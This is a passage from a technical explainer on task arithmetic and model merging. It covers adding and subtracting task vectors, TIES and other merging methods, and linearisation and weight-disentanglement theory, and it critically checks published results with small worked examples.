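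The number λ sets how far the weights move. If τ is a single task vector, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0.5 gives weights halfway between the pretrained and fine-tuned ones. Subtracting τ moves the weights in the opposite direction, to values that no training run produced. Ilharco and colleagues chose λ by trying values from 0 to 1 and testing each resulting model on data held back from training.

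### Adding task vectors

Their main experiments used CLIP models fine-tuned separately on eight tasks: recognising cars, textures, scenes, traffic signs, handwritten digits and house numbers, and classifying two sets of satellite images. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with the names of the possible classes, so a new task needs no new weights, and all eight models have the same set of parameters with different values.

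Ilharco and colleagues scored each combined model on each task as a percentage of the accuracy of the model fine-tuned for that task. Models that combined two task vectors averaged 98.9%. The best model that combined all eight reached 91.2%, compared with 99.4% for one model trained on the eight tasks together. The largest CLIP model scores about 69% on this scale without fine-tuning, so the drop from 100% to 91.2% is over a quarter of the roughly 31 points that fine-tuning added.

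Task vectors often combined best when each was scaled by a λ between 0.3 and 0.5. With two vectors and λ = 0.5, the result is the average of the two fine-tuned models' weights. The accuracy of the combined models correlated at 0.99 with the accuracy of ensembles of the same two networks. Zhou and colleagues had found that averaged weights behave like averaged features when both networks learned the same task, and this correlation suggests that something similar happens with different tasks.

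Text models gave more variable results. Ilharco and colleagues downloaded six versions of T5, a Google language model, that other people had fine-tuned on tasks such as summarising news and answering questions. When they added the weight differences from two of these models, the combined model retained on average 96.7% of the performance of the separate fine-tuned models. In another test, they searched 427 published checkpoints for vectors that would improve T5 models already fine-tuned on one of four language tasks. Adding the best vectors raised the average score by only half a point.

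Ilharco and colleagues speculate that task vectors combine well because they are nearly perpendicular. The largest cosines were among the three tasks that involve reading digits (handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs) and between the two satellite tasks. Chance and seed noise both produce low cosines, so these larger ones are more informative. They could reflect a shared skill or just similar images.

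Perpendicular vectors can still interfere with each other. In the two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, raising w₁ and raising w₂ are perpendicular changes, but the effect of making both is not the sum of their separate effects.

### Sign conflicts and TIES

The simplest kind of interference occurs when one task needs a weight to rise and another needs it to fall. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, describe a popular remedy called TIES-Merging. It trims each task vector by setting its smallest entries to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. For each parameter, it then sums the remaining entries, averages those with the same sign as the total, and ignores the rest.

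Suppose a model has three parameters, and trimming keeps the two largest entries of each vector:

| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector A | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Task vector B | −1 | −5 | 3 |
| Plain sum | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| A after trimming | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | −5 | 3 |
| Elected sign | + | − | + |
| TIES result | 6 | −5 | 3 |

On parameter 1, TIES removes B's small opposing entry and restores A's full change. On parameter 2, TIES keeps the negative sign because B's change of −5 is slightly larger in size than A's +4, so the merged model gets B's full change. That is further from A's +4 than the −1 that plain addition gives. If parameter 2 matters more to task A, the merged model may be worse as a result.

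TIES also makes the merged vector longer. Its length here is about 8.4, compared with 6.5 for the plain sum and 3.2 for the average of A and B.

Whether two vectors conflict in sign depends on the coordinates. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) agree in every sign, but after a rotation by 45 degrees they are about (1.4, 2.8) and (−1.4, 2.8), whose first entries have opposite signs. Rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves its function unchanged, so TIES can give different merged models for two ways of writing the same networks. Plain addition doesn't have this problem, because adding before or after the rotation gives the same result.

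### More models and larger models

Most early tests used models with fewer than a billion parameters and combined only a few at a time. In 2024, Yadav and colleagues merged up to eight specialised versions of Google's PaLM-2, at sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. At 8 billion parameters, task arithmetic retained 66% of the specialised models' performance when they merged two models but only 39% with eight. When they started from a checkpoint already fine-tuned to follow instructions, it retained 91% with two and 86% with eight. Such a checkpoint probably does better on many of the tasks before any merging, which may explain part of the difference. Larger models generally merged better, and among the largest instruction-tuned models, simple averaging did about as well as TIES.

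Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, looked for a formula that would predict these effects. They evaluated 10,866 merged models, mainly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The specialists covered nine fields of mathematics, science and programming. For a model with N parameters and k merged specialists, the average loss closely followed

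$$L(N,k)=L_\infty(N)+\frac{A(N)}{k+b}$$

where b is a small constant. Larger models had a lower floor L_∞. Five specialists typically gave 85% of the improvement available from nine, and six gave 90%. With eight specialists at 32 billion parameters, the four merging methods differed by about 2% or less. Scores on practical tasks were noisier and stopped improving sooner than the loss.

The 1/k term comes from averaging. Suppose the task vectors have mean μ and covariance Σ, which records how they spread around that mean. The average of k randomly chosen vectors then has the same mean μ but covariance Σ/k. Let g and H be the first and second derivatives of the loss at the base checkpoint, and let c be the total weight given to the vectors. Expanding the loss to second order gives an expected value of

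$$L(\theta_{\text{base}})+c\,g^{\top}\mu+\tfrac12c^2\mu^{\top}H\mu+\frac{c^2}{2k}\operatorname{Tr}(H\Sigma)$$

Only the last term depends on k. It measures the harm from differences among the specialists, and it shrinks as more of them are averaged.

As k grows, the merged model therefore approaches the base checkpoint plus a multiple of the average task vector, while each specialist's contribution shrinks to 1/k of its original size. This is more like averaging away seed noise than collecting nine separate skills. The nine specialists may also have had a lot in common, because they all learned from solutions written by one model, DeepSeek-R1. However, the same formula fitted a wider pool of 16 specialities that included Japanese, Korean and medicine.

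### Why plain addition sometimes beats newer methods

Publicly available models rarely have such neatly separated purposes. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four Llama and Qwen models and merged random selections from twelve published fine-tuned versions of each. They tested the results on 16 general benchmarks. The table gives the change in average accuracy from the base checkpoint, in percentage points:

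| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

The last three methods adjust the singular values or singular vectors of the updates. Iso-C, for example, makes all the singular values of the merged update equal. The fine-tuned models individually scored an average of 1.11 points below their base models, so the gain from task arithmetic did not come from picking good models. For three of the four base models, merging all twelve fine-tuned versions also gave a higher score than the best one alone.

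In this experiment, however, "task arithmetic" meant averaging the task vectors, since Hitit and colleagues divided their sum by the number of models. The cosines between the vectors were near zero, some positive and some negative. If twelve vectors of length *l* are perpendicular, their sum has length √12·*l*, or about 3.5*l*, while their average has length *l*/√12, or about 0.29*l*. The averaged models therefore stayed close to the base model. When the researchers left out the division, accuracy fell rapidly as λ rose. These results support averaging many task vectors and count against adding them at full strength.

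It may also explain why TIES did worse. Hitit and colleagues hypothesize that averaging shrinks the parts of the vectors that have nothing in common, while TIES, through its trimming and sign election, stops large entries from cancelling. In support, they found that the merged TIES vector grew quickly as λ rose, and that accuracy fell as it grew.

A gain on general benchmarks doesn't show that the merged model kept each specialist's skill. Hitit and colleagues tested this more directly by merging three mathematics models with three medical ones. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the six-model merge did nearly as well in each field as a merge of that field's three models alone. They didn't compare the six-model merge with the individual specialists, so both kinds of merge may have lost some skill.

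### Skills that do not survive merging

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, made the comparison with specialists. They fine-tuned several language models on eight standard language tasks and merged all eight versions of each. The accuracies for the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, in per cent, were:

| Task | Specialist | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE |
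|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| Inference (RTE) | 89.9 | 87.4 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
| Grammar (CoLA) | 86.1 | 82.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers (QNLI) | 95.3 | 88.1 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Pronouns (WNLI) | 78.9 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

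DARE sets randomly chosen entries of each task vector to zero and enlarges the others to compensate. Its scores of 0% on tasks with two possible answers probably mean that the model no longer gave a recognisable answer.

Plain addition kept most of the skill on five tasks and failed badly on two, which also failed under the other methods. The identical scores on duplicate questions suggest that all three merged models gave the same answer to every pair. Cao and colleagues confirmed statistically that the losses depended much more on the task than on the merging method. They also merged 25 random groups of eight LoRA models based on Mistral-7B, and only one group stayed within 10% of the original performance.

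Larger models were not clearly easier to merge in this study. The average relative loss from task arithmetic was 13.6% for the Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, 17.0% for 7 billion and 19.1% for 14 billion. The losses varied widely around these averages, so they don't establish that larger models are harder to merge, but they make the benefit of scale look less general than Yadav and colleagues' results suggested.

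Cao and colleagues also measured the cosines between task vectors and how often the vectors disagreed in sign. Both were at most weakly related to which merges failed, while differences between the models' internal representations were strongly correlated with failure. If this holds more widely, sign conflicts like the one on parameter 2 do occur but are not the main reason that merging destroys skills.

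### Subtracting a task vector

Subtraction reverses the change that fine-tuning made, in the hope of making the model worse at one task only. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted each of the eight image task vectors from CLIP, using the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the base checkpoint's accuracy on ImageNet. For the largest model, average accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | The task to be forgotten | ImageNet |
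|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in each layer, so its small effect shows that the direction matters. Gradient ascent trains the model to increase its loss on the task, and it ruined the model for other pictures too. That comparison is biased towards subtraction, because the researchers scaled back the task vector to protect ImageNet accuracy but used gradient ascent at full strength. Moving only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model gave a better trade-off than subtraction.

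Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments. The share of its generated texts that an automatic classifier judged toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from this fine-tuning from the base model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector changed neither toxicity nor perplexity. In the smallest GPT-2, subtracting the task vector lowered the share only from 3.7% to 2.5%. A random vector lowered it to 3.2%, which is seven more toxic texts out of the 1,000 generated by each model.

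Toxicity in GPT-2 Large therefore rises in one direction and falls in the other, which is part of the evidence needed to show that the direction corresponds to a concept. However, the vector came from online comments, so it also encodes their subjects and style. Fine-tuning on mild comments from the same source also lowered toxicity, to 1.8%. Subtracting the mild-comment vector would be a useful further control. If that also made the model less toxic, moving away from online comments in general would explain some of the effect.

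### Is the skill gone?

Low accuracy after subtraction could mean that the model has lost the information it needs for the task, or that it still has the information but no longer uses it to give the right answer. The result for handwritten digits favours the second explanation. After subtraction, the largest CLIP model identified only 2.69% of digits correctly. A model whose answers didn't depend on the digit shown would get about 10% right. The CLIP model scored far below that, so its answers must still depend on the digit, and it seems to have kept information that distinguishes one digit from another.

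This argument works for only one task and one model, since the two smaller CLIP models scored 9.55% and 16.7%. Ilharco and colleagues tested only the edited models' behaviour. More direct tests would be to train a linear probe to read the digit from the edited model's activations, or to measure how quickly fine-tuning restores the skill. If the edited model relearned the skill much faster than a model without it could learn it, subtraction would have suppressed the skill rather than removed it.

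They found that subtraction works best where fine-tuning had improved accuracy most. It worked less well for identifying celebrities' faces, where fine-tuning had brought little gain, and they acknowledge that a behaviour is harder to remove this way if the base checkpoint already shows it strongly. This limits subtraction as a method of forgetting, because people are most likely to want to remove skills that a model already has.

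Subtracting a task vector also need not have the opposite effect of adding it. Suppose fine-tuning changes the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (2, 2), which changes its output from x to 4x. Subtracting the task vector once from the original weights gives (0, 0) and an output of 0. Subtracting it twice gives (−1, −1), and the output is x again.

### What a working analogy shows

Ilharco and colleagues also tested whether task vectors support analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen". To improve a model's recognition of sketched lions without any sketches of lions, for example, they would compute

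$$\tau_{\text{sketched lions}}\approx\tau_{\text{sketched dogs}}+\tau_{\text{photographed lions}}-\tau_{\text{photographed dogs}}$$

This would work perfectly if every task vector were the sum of a style part and an animal part. The photograph and dog parts would cancel, leaving a sketch part and a lion part.

The experiment split 125 kinds of object into two halves, each with photographs and sketches. Without using any pictures from the target group, the analogy raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 points across three CLIP models. The gain was about 6.3 points when the target was sketches but only 0.5 when it was photographs, where the base models already scored between 86% and 96%. A simpler explanation for the uneven gains is that fine-tuning on sketches of other objects may improve a model's accuracy on sketches in general. The published comparison doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't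 include the vector from that fine-tuning on its own.

The subtraction seems to have helped. When Ilharco and colleagues let each vector have its own λ, the best average values were 0.32 for both added vectors and 0.28 for the subtracted one. If the subtraction were useless, the subtracted vector's best value should have been near zero. But subtraction could help by cancelling general effects of fine-tuning that all three vectors share, even if none of them contains a separate part for "sketch" or "lion".

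The version with kings and queens has a more serious flaw. Ilharco and colleagues collected 50 pictures each of kings, queens, men and women, and fine-tuned CLIP on one category at a time. Because CLIP had already learned these words, they used the label "something" for each category instead. To make a model that recognises kings, they added the vectors for queens and men and subtracted the vector for women. The largest model's accuracy on kings rose from 0% to 100%, and its ImageNet accuracy fell by only one percentage point.

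All three vectors came from training the model to answer "something" for pictures of people, so adding two of them and subtracting one still pushes the model towards that answer. The queen vector alone might have worked just as well on kings. A model that labelled every portrait "something" would also score 100% on kings, and the researchers did not report whether theirs gave queens the same label.

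The sentiment experiment has a better baseline. The aim was to tell positive from negative reviews on Yelp without labelled Yelp reviews. Ilharco and colleagues started with a task vector for sentiment in Amazon reviews, added a vector from plain text prediction on Yelp reviews, and subtracted the corresponding vector for Amazon. They also did the reverse, with Amazon as the target. Accuracy in per cent for three sizes of T5 was:

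| Target and model | Trained on the other site's labels | Analogy | Trained on the target's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, small | 88.6 | 89.9 | 91.1 |
| Yelp, base | 92.3 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| Yelp, large | 95.0 | 95.1 | 95.5 |
| Amazon, small | 87.9 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| Amazon, base | 90.8 | 92.7 | 93.2 |
| Amazon, large | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.5 |

The analogy helped in all six cases, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. Most of the skill had already carried over from one site to the other, because people praise and complain in similar words on both. The extra gain is evidence that a weight difference can adapt a model from one kind of text to another, in this case from one site's reviews to the other's. The sentiment vector itself still came from ordinary training on labelled examples.

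## Why does adding weight differences work, and when should it fail?

The two-weight network from earlier sections shows in miniature why addition can go wrong. With its weights renamed a and b, it is

$$f(x)=abx$$

At a = b = 1 the network outputs x, and raising either weight by 0.1 gives 1.1x. Raising both gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21x, while adding the two separate effects predicts 1.20x. The error is 0.01x, or 5% of the predicted change. In the earlier example, raising both weights by 1 gave 4x instead of the predicted 3x, so the error was half of the predicted change. Making the steps ten times larger makes the predicted change ten times larger and the error a hundred times larger.

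Addition should therefore work if fine-tuning moves the weights only a little. This early explanation for task arithmetic turned out to be incomplete for CLIP.

### The linear account

For a small weight change τ, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates a network's output by

$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\tau\cdot\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$$

The gradient ∇f lists how fast the output changes with each weight. For f(x) = abx at a = b = 1, the gradient is (x, x), so the formula gives x + xΔa + xΔb, where Δa and Δb are the increases in the two weights.

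A linearised network follows this formula exactly, however large τ is. Its output can depend on the input x in a complicated way, but the effects of weight changes always add, and subtracting a vector has the opposite effect of adding it. With τ = (1, 1), the linearised version of abx outputs 3x after addition and −x after subtraction, a change of 2x each way from x, while the real network outputs 4x and 0.

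The same approximation describes how learning spreads from one input to another. A training step on an example x′ changes the weights by some multiple of ∇f(x′). To first order, the output for another input x then changes by the same multiple of

$$k(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

This function is the neural tangent kernel. For the two-weight network, it is 2xx′, so a step that raises the output for an input of 1 by 0.2 raises the output for an input of 5 by 1.0.

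In theory, the linear approximation becomes exact as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, and it stays exact during training. Wortsman and others suggested that it might also hold during fine-tuning, since fine-tuning changes a pretrained network much less than pretraining did.

Even perfect linearity would not be enough to keep two skills intact, because it makes the effects of the weight differences add up without confining each effect to its own task's inputs. If x is a photograph of a car and τ₂ comes from fine-tuning on digits, the linearised network still adds τ₂·∇f(x) to its output for the car. Addition preserves the car skill only if this term is close to zero.

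### Testing the linear account on CLIP

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested whether CLIP behaves like its linearisation, using the eight image tasks from Ilharco and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned CLIP as usual and added the resulting task vectors to the linearised network. With one vector at a time, the linearised network was clearly less accurate than the real one, so fine-tuning had moved the weights outside the region where the linear approximation is accurate.

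That didn't settle the question, because addition might still have depended only on the linear part of each vector's effect. The researchers therefore added all eight vectors in both networks, choosing the best common coefficient for each. Average accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the real network | 71.4 | 75.5 | 85.1 |
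| The same vectors in the linearised network | 57.1 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Vectors from linearised fine-tuning, in the linearised network | 76.5 | 81.3 | 88.5 |

If the linear account were correct, the second and third rows would be nearly equal. For ViT-B/32, addition gained 23.0 points in the real network but only 8.7 in the linearised one. Much of these vectors' effect must therefore depend on the higher-order terms that linearisation leaves out.

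After addition, the linearised ViT-B/32 kept 81.9% of its single-task accuracy, while the real network kept 76.5%, so the experiment does not show that the higher-order terms help the vectors combine. Dividing the scores in the table by these shares suggests that average single-task accuracy was about 70% for the linearised network and 93% for the real one, so the linearised network was already far behind before addition. The higher-order terms seem to account for much of each skill and also to cause some of the interference between skills.

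The last row of the table comes from fine-tuning the linearised network itself, so that each vector is trained for the network it is applied to. This recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy, gave the best results for addition, and also improved subtraction. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on the task to be forgotten fell to 24.0% with ordinary vectors, 14.8% with the same vectors applied to the linearised network, and 10.9% with linearised fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy was nearly the same in all three cases.

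Linearised fine-tuning makes the network take two or three times as long to run. The improved model stores the base weights and the weight difference separately and combines them through the Taylor formula, so it is not the original network with new weights. Its success therefore shows how well weight differences would combine if the network's output depended linearly on its weights, which in the original network it does not.

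### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced linearity with a different requirement. Suppose each task t has its own set of inputs D_t, and no input belongs to two tasks. A network is weight-disentangled for a set of task vectors if

$$f\Big(x;\theta_0+\sum_t\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\begin{cases}f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_i\tau_i)&\text{if }x\in D_i\\[2pt]f(x;\theta_0)&\text{if }x\text{ belongs to no task}\end{cases}$$

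for the coefficients α in use. On a photograph of a car, the model with all the vectors must give the same output as the model with only the car vector. On an input from none of the tasks, it must behave like the base checkpoint.

A network can meet this requirement without being linear in its weights. Take the two-unit network from the section on symmetries, in which one unit handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones:

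$$f(x)=v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_1x)+v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_2x)$$

The network starts with u₁ = v₁ = 1 and u₂ = v₂ = −1, and outputs x. One task vector raises u₁ and v₁ by 1, which changes the output to 4x for positive inputs. Another lowers u₂ and v₂ by 1, which does the same for negative inputs. Adding both gives 4x everywhere, so neither vector affects the other's task. Adding only half of the first vector gives 2.25x for positive inputs, whereas it would give 2.5x if the output were linear in the weights.

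The separation fails if a coefficient goes too far. Subtracting the first vector twice makes u₁ = v₁ = −1, so the first unit responds to negative inputs. The output for those inputs becomes 2x, although this vector was supposed to affect only positive inputs.

To measure how far a real network departs from the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues defined the disentanglement error for two tasks:

$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\Pr_{x\in D_t}\big[\text{the model with }\alpha_t\tau_t\text{ and the model with both vectors give different answers}\big]$$

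If adding the digit vector changes 3% of the answers about cars, and adding the car vector changes 5% of the answers about digits, the error is 0.08. The error counts changed answers, whether or not they are correct, so a model that keeps giving the same wrong answers can have an error of zero.

For CLIP ViT-B/32, over coefficients from −3 to 3, this error was low around the base checkpoint and rose when both coefficients went above 1. This agrees with the finding that the best coefficients for addition are usually below 1. Some of this pattern would appear in any network, because very small coefficients change few answers. Low error is therefore informative only when each vector is strong enough to teach its task. Larger CLIP models and linearised models had wider low-error regions. T5, a language model, also had a low-error region when the two tasks were film-review sentiment and question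 answering.

Weight disentanglement is more a precise description of successful task arithmetic than an explanation of it, because its definition restates what adding weight differences is supposed to achieve. Explaining why the addition works requires knowing what makes a network disentangled.

### What pretraining contributes

Pretraining appears to be necessary for addition to work. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the addition experiment with networks that started from random weights. ViT-B/32 reached an average accuracy of 48.5% when fine-tuned on one task at a time, so it did learn something about each task. When they added all eight vectors to the random starting weights, accuracy was only 5.5%, almost the same as the 5.3% before any training. The disentanglement error was high for every pair of tasks they examined.

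The size of the drop may be partly due to how much fine-tuning must learn from a random start. It must learn features for edges and shapes as well as the task, and the eight sets of new features then interfere with each other in the same units. A pretrained network already has most of the edge and shape features, and fine-tuning can leave them largely unchanged.

Adding weight differences can also work in a model that, unlike CLIP, was pretrained without text. Another test used a ViT-B/16 trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's fixed list of classes. This closed-vocabulary model cannot name new classes, so each task needs a new final layer that starts from random weights. Adding the eight vectors still gave an average accuracy of 54.9%, well below the 75.5% of the CLIP model of the same size. Linearised fine-tuning did worse here, at 41.8%, because it taught the individual tasks less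 well.

The neural tangent kernel may explain why pretrained and random networks differ. Its eigenfunctions are the basic patterns from which a linearised network builds whatever it learns. If the patterns used for satellite images are close to zero on photographs of cars, learning about satellite images barely changes the network's output on those photographs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues prove that this kind of localisation is sufficient for task arithmetic in a linearised network. They estimated the patterns in CLIP from 200 images per dataset and found them much stronger on the training task's images than on those of a control task. Localisation was far weaker in a randomly initialised network.

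Localisation is not strictly necessary, because patterns that extend over both tasks can cancel on one of them. The proof also applies only to the linearised network, so it leaves out the higher-order terms that mattered in the CLIP experiment.

### When related tasks help or hurt each other

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, prove results for a transformer without linearising it, but they simplify nearly everything else to do so. Their transformer has one single-head attention layer, followed by one layer of ReLU units with fixed output weights. It has many hidden units, starts from small random weights, and trains for long enough on large enough batches.

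Each input is a collection of tokens, and each task has one pattern μ, a vector of length 1. Some tokens equal μ, some equal −μ, and the rest don't affect the label. The label is positive if more tokens equal μ than −μ. Crude sentiment analysis works this way, with words of praise as μ and words of complaint as −μ.

The relation between two tasks is then a single number, α = μ₁·μ₂. Tasks are aligned if α is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative. Li and colleagues study the model

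$$\theta_0+\tau_1+\lambda\tau_2$$

and prove that it performs both tasks if α ≥ 0 and λ is at least 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. The error on the first task can also grow with λ, so λ must not be too large. The threshold makes sense because τ₁ already supplies a share α of what the second task needs. Irrelevant tasks need nearly the whole second vector, while tasks with α = 0.9 need only about a tenth of it. For contradictory tasks, no value of λ gives a low error on both.

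They compared these predictions with a real image transformer that classified digits as odd or even. The digits were red or green. In the first task, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In the second task, colour was unrelated to the label, related to it in much the same way, or related to it in the opposite way. The researchers estimated α from the similarity of the two fine-tuned models' outputs, which gave 0.16, 0.89 and −0.85. The table gives the best λ they found and the accuracy on each task in per cent:

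| Aim | Tasks | Best λ | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perform both | Irrelevant | 1.4 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| Perform both | Aligned | 0.2 | 95.6 | 92.5 |
| Perform both | Contradictory | 0.6 | 79.5 | 62.5 |
| Forget task 2 | Irrelevant | −0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
| Forget task 2 | Aligned | 0.0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Forget task 2 | Contradictory | −1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

The pattern fits the theory well. Aligned tasks needed only a little of the second vector, and one model could not handle two contradictory tasks without large losses. Making a model forget one of two aligned tasks also failed, because whatever damaged the second task also damaged the first. The theorem allows this kind of forgetting only when the alignment is weak.

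"Forgetting" is used broadly in these results. An accuracy of 5% on a question with two answers is too far below chance to come from guessing, as is the largest CLIP model's 2.69% on digits. Under the theorem for irrelevant tasks, λ = 0 also qualifies as successful forgetting. The starting network is random and has never learned the second task, so leaving out τ₂ is enough. The proof therefore doesn't cover the harder problem of removing a skill that the base checkpoint already has.

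The random start also seems to conflict with the finding that addition fails without pretraining. This is probably because the theorem assumes data in which each task's pattern is already a clean direction. In photographs, such patterns are spread over many pixels, and a network has to learn features that extract them. Pretraining may provide those features, and with them the clean directions that the theorem assumes.

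Li and colleagues also prove that task vectors from known tasks can be combined to perform a new one. This requires the known tasks' patterns to be perpendicular, and the new task's pattern to overlap with at least one of them. The coefficients must be large enough to produce a clear answer, but not so large that errors build up. In a test with coloured digits, the best combination was 1.2 times one vector minus 0.6 times another. It reached 91.7% on the new task, compared with 88.1% and 45.1% for the two fine-tuned models and 92.2% for fine-tuning directly on the new task.

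### Disjoint features and perpendicular updates

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that a base checkpoint needs task-feature specialisation in order to be disentangled. This means that different tasks rely on disjoint sets of features in each layer. A feature here is one column w_k of a weight matrix, which turns the layer's input into a single number. A task relies on that feature if changing the number would change the network's output on the task's inputs.

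Their first theorem assumes complete specialisation and a linearised network. If x is a photograph of a car and τ is the digit vector, the disturbance to the output is

$$\tau\cdot\nabla f(x)=\sum_k \tau_k\cdot\nabla_{w_k}f(x)$$

where τ_k is the change that fine-tuning made to column k. If the digit task does not use feature k, fine-tuning on digits leaves that column alone and τ_k is zero. If it does use feature k, the car task does not, and the gradient on the car photograph is zero. Every term vanishes, so the digit vector has no effect on cars.

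The reasoning is valid, but both assumptions are strong. CLIP does not stay in the linear regime, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks usually share features.

The formula also shows why the angle between two task vectors doesn't reliably predict interference. Interference depends on the angle between one task's vector and the gradients on the other task's inputs. In f(x) = abx, the changes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but neither is perpendicular to the gradient (x, x), so each changes the output for every input except zero. This may be why Cao and colleagues found that the cosines between task vectors did little to predict which merges would fail.

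Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that specialisation can be detected, because columns used by different tasks should be perpendicular. As evidence, they report that the angles between columns in a pretrained CLIP ViT-B/16 peak sharply at 90 degrees. Random columns would produce the same peak, since random vectors with 768 entries are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular. The peak would therefore also appear in a randomly initialised network, where task arithmetic fails.

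They also use Bayes' theorem to argue that perpendicular columns make specialisation more likely. In their formula, the probability of specialisation given perpendicular columns is the prior probability of specialisation divided by the overall probability of perpendicular columns. If 99% of networks have nearly perpendicular columns, observing them raises a 10% probability of specialisation to only 10.1%.

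The two-unit network above is a counterexample to the claim that specialised features must be perpendicular. Positive inputs use only the first unit and negative inputs use only the second, so specialisation is complete. Inputs of 1 and −1 in equal numbers also have the mean of zero and variance of one that the derivation assumes. But the two input weights are 1 and −1, which point in opposite directions. The derivation mistakenly treats a correlation between two features as if changing one would change the other.

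The practical part of the study is OrthoReg, which adds a penalty to the loss during fine-tuning:

$$\sum_\ell\big\|\Delta W_\ell^{\top}\Delta W_\ell-I\big\|_F^2$$

ΔW_ℓ is the change to the weight matrix of layer ℓ, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars denote the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero if the columns of each ΔW_ℓ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

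This condition applies to each task's update separately. If two tasks both had the identity matrix as their update, for example, each would have a penalty of zero, even though the cosine between them would be 1. To conclude that OrthoReg separates tasks, the second theorem therefore assumes that the updates for different tasks are independent random draws. It also assumes a linearised network in which all of a task's examples push the output in roughly the same direction. But in binary classification, examples of the two classes push the output in opposite directions.

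The assumption of independence does nearly all the work. Let A and B be random matrices with m rows and d perpendicular columns of length 1. Each entry of B has a mean square of 1/m, and different entries are uncorrelated, so the squared dot product of A and B averages d/m. Dividing by their squared lengths, d each, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2]=\frac{d/m}{d\cdot d}=\frac{1}{md}$$

Making the columns within each random matrix perpendicular to one another does not increase the separation between two such matrices, because the average squared cosine between them is exactly the same with or without this constraint. For 768 by 768 matrices, the typical cosine is about 0.0013 in both cases.

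The theorem doesn't explain why OrthoReg works, but OrthoReg still improved the merged models. With ordinary fine-tuning on the eight image tasks, it raised average accuracy after addition from 70.3% to 73.4% for ViT-B/32 and from 84.1% to 88.2% for ViT-L/14, and it reduced the cosines between task vectors. Training the larger model on one task took 177 minutes with OrthoReg, compared with 158 for ordinary fine-tuning and 281 for linearised fine-tuning.

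With OrthoReg, the merged ViT-L/14 kept 100.1% of the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, up from 89.2%, which Liu and colleagues describe as a near-total absence of interference. But dividing the merged model's accuracy by the percentage kept gives an estimate of the separate models' accuracy, and this suggests that OrthoReg lowered it from about 94% to 88%. For ViT-B/32, the estimated drop is from 91% to 78%. Much of the increase in the percentage kept therefore comes from the separate models being less accurate.

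### Traits that apply to every input

The definition of weight disentanglement requires tasks with separate inputs. Photographs of cars and pictures of digits meet this condition, but a trait such as politeness does not, because a model can be polite or rude in reply to almost any input.

Applying the definition to such a case produces an absurd result. Suppose τ_p is a politeness vector, τ_c is a vector for summarising contracts, and x is a request for a summary. Since x belongs to both tasks, disentanglement would require

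$$f(x;\theta_0+\tau_p+\tau_c)=f(x;\theta_0+\tau_p)=f(x;\theta_0+\tau_c)$$

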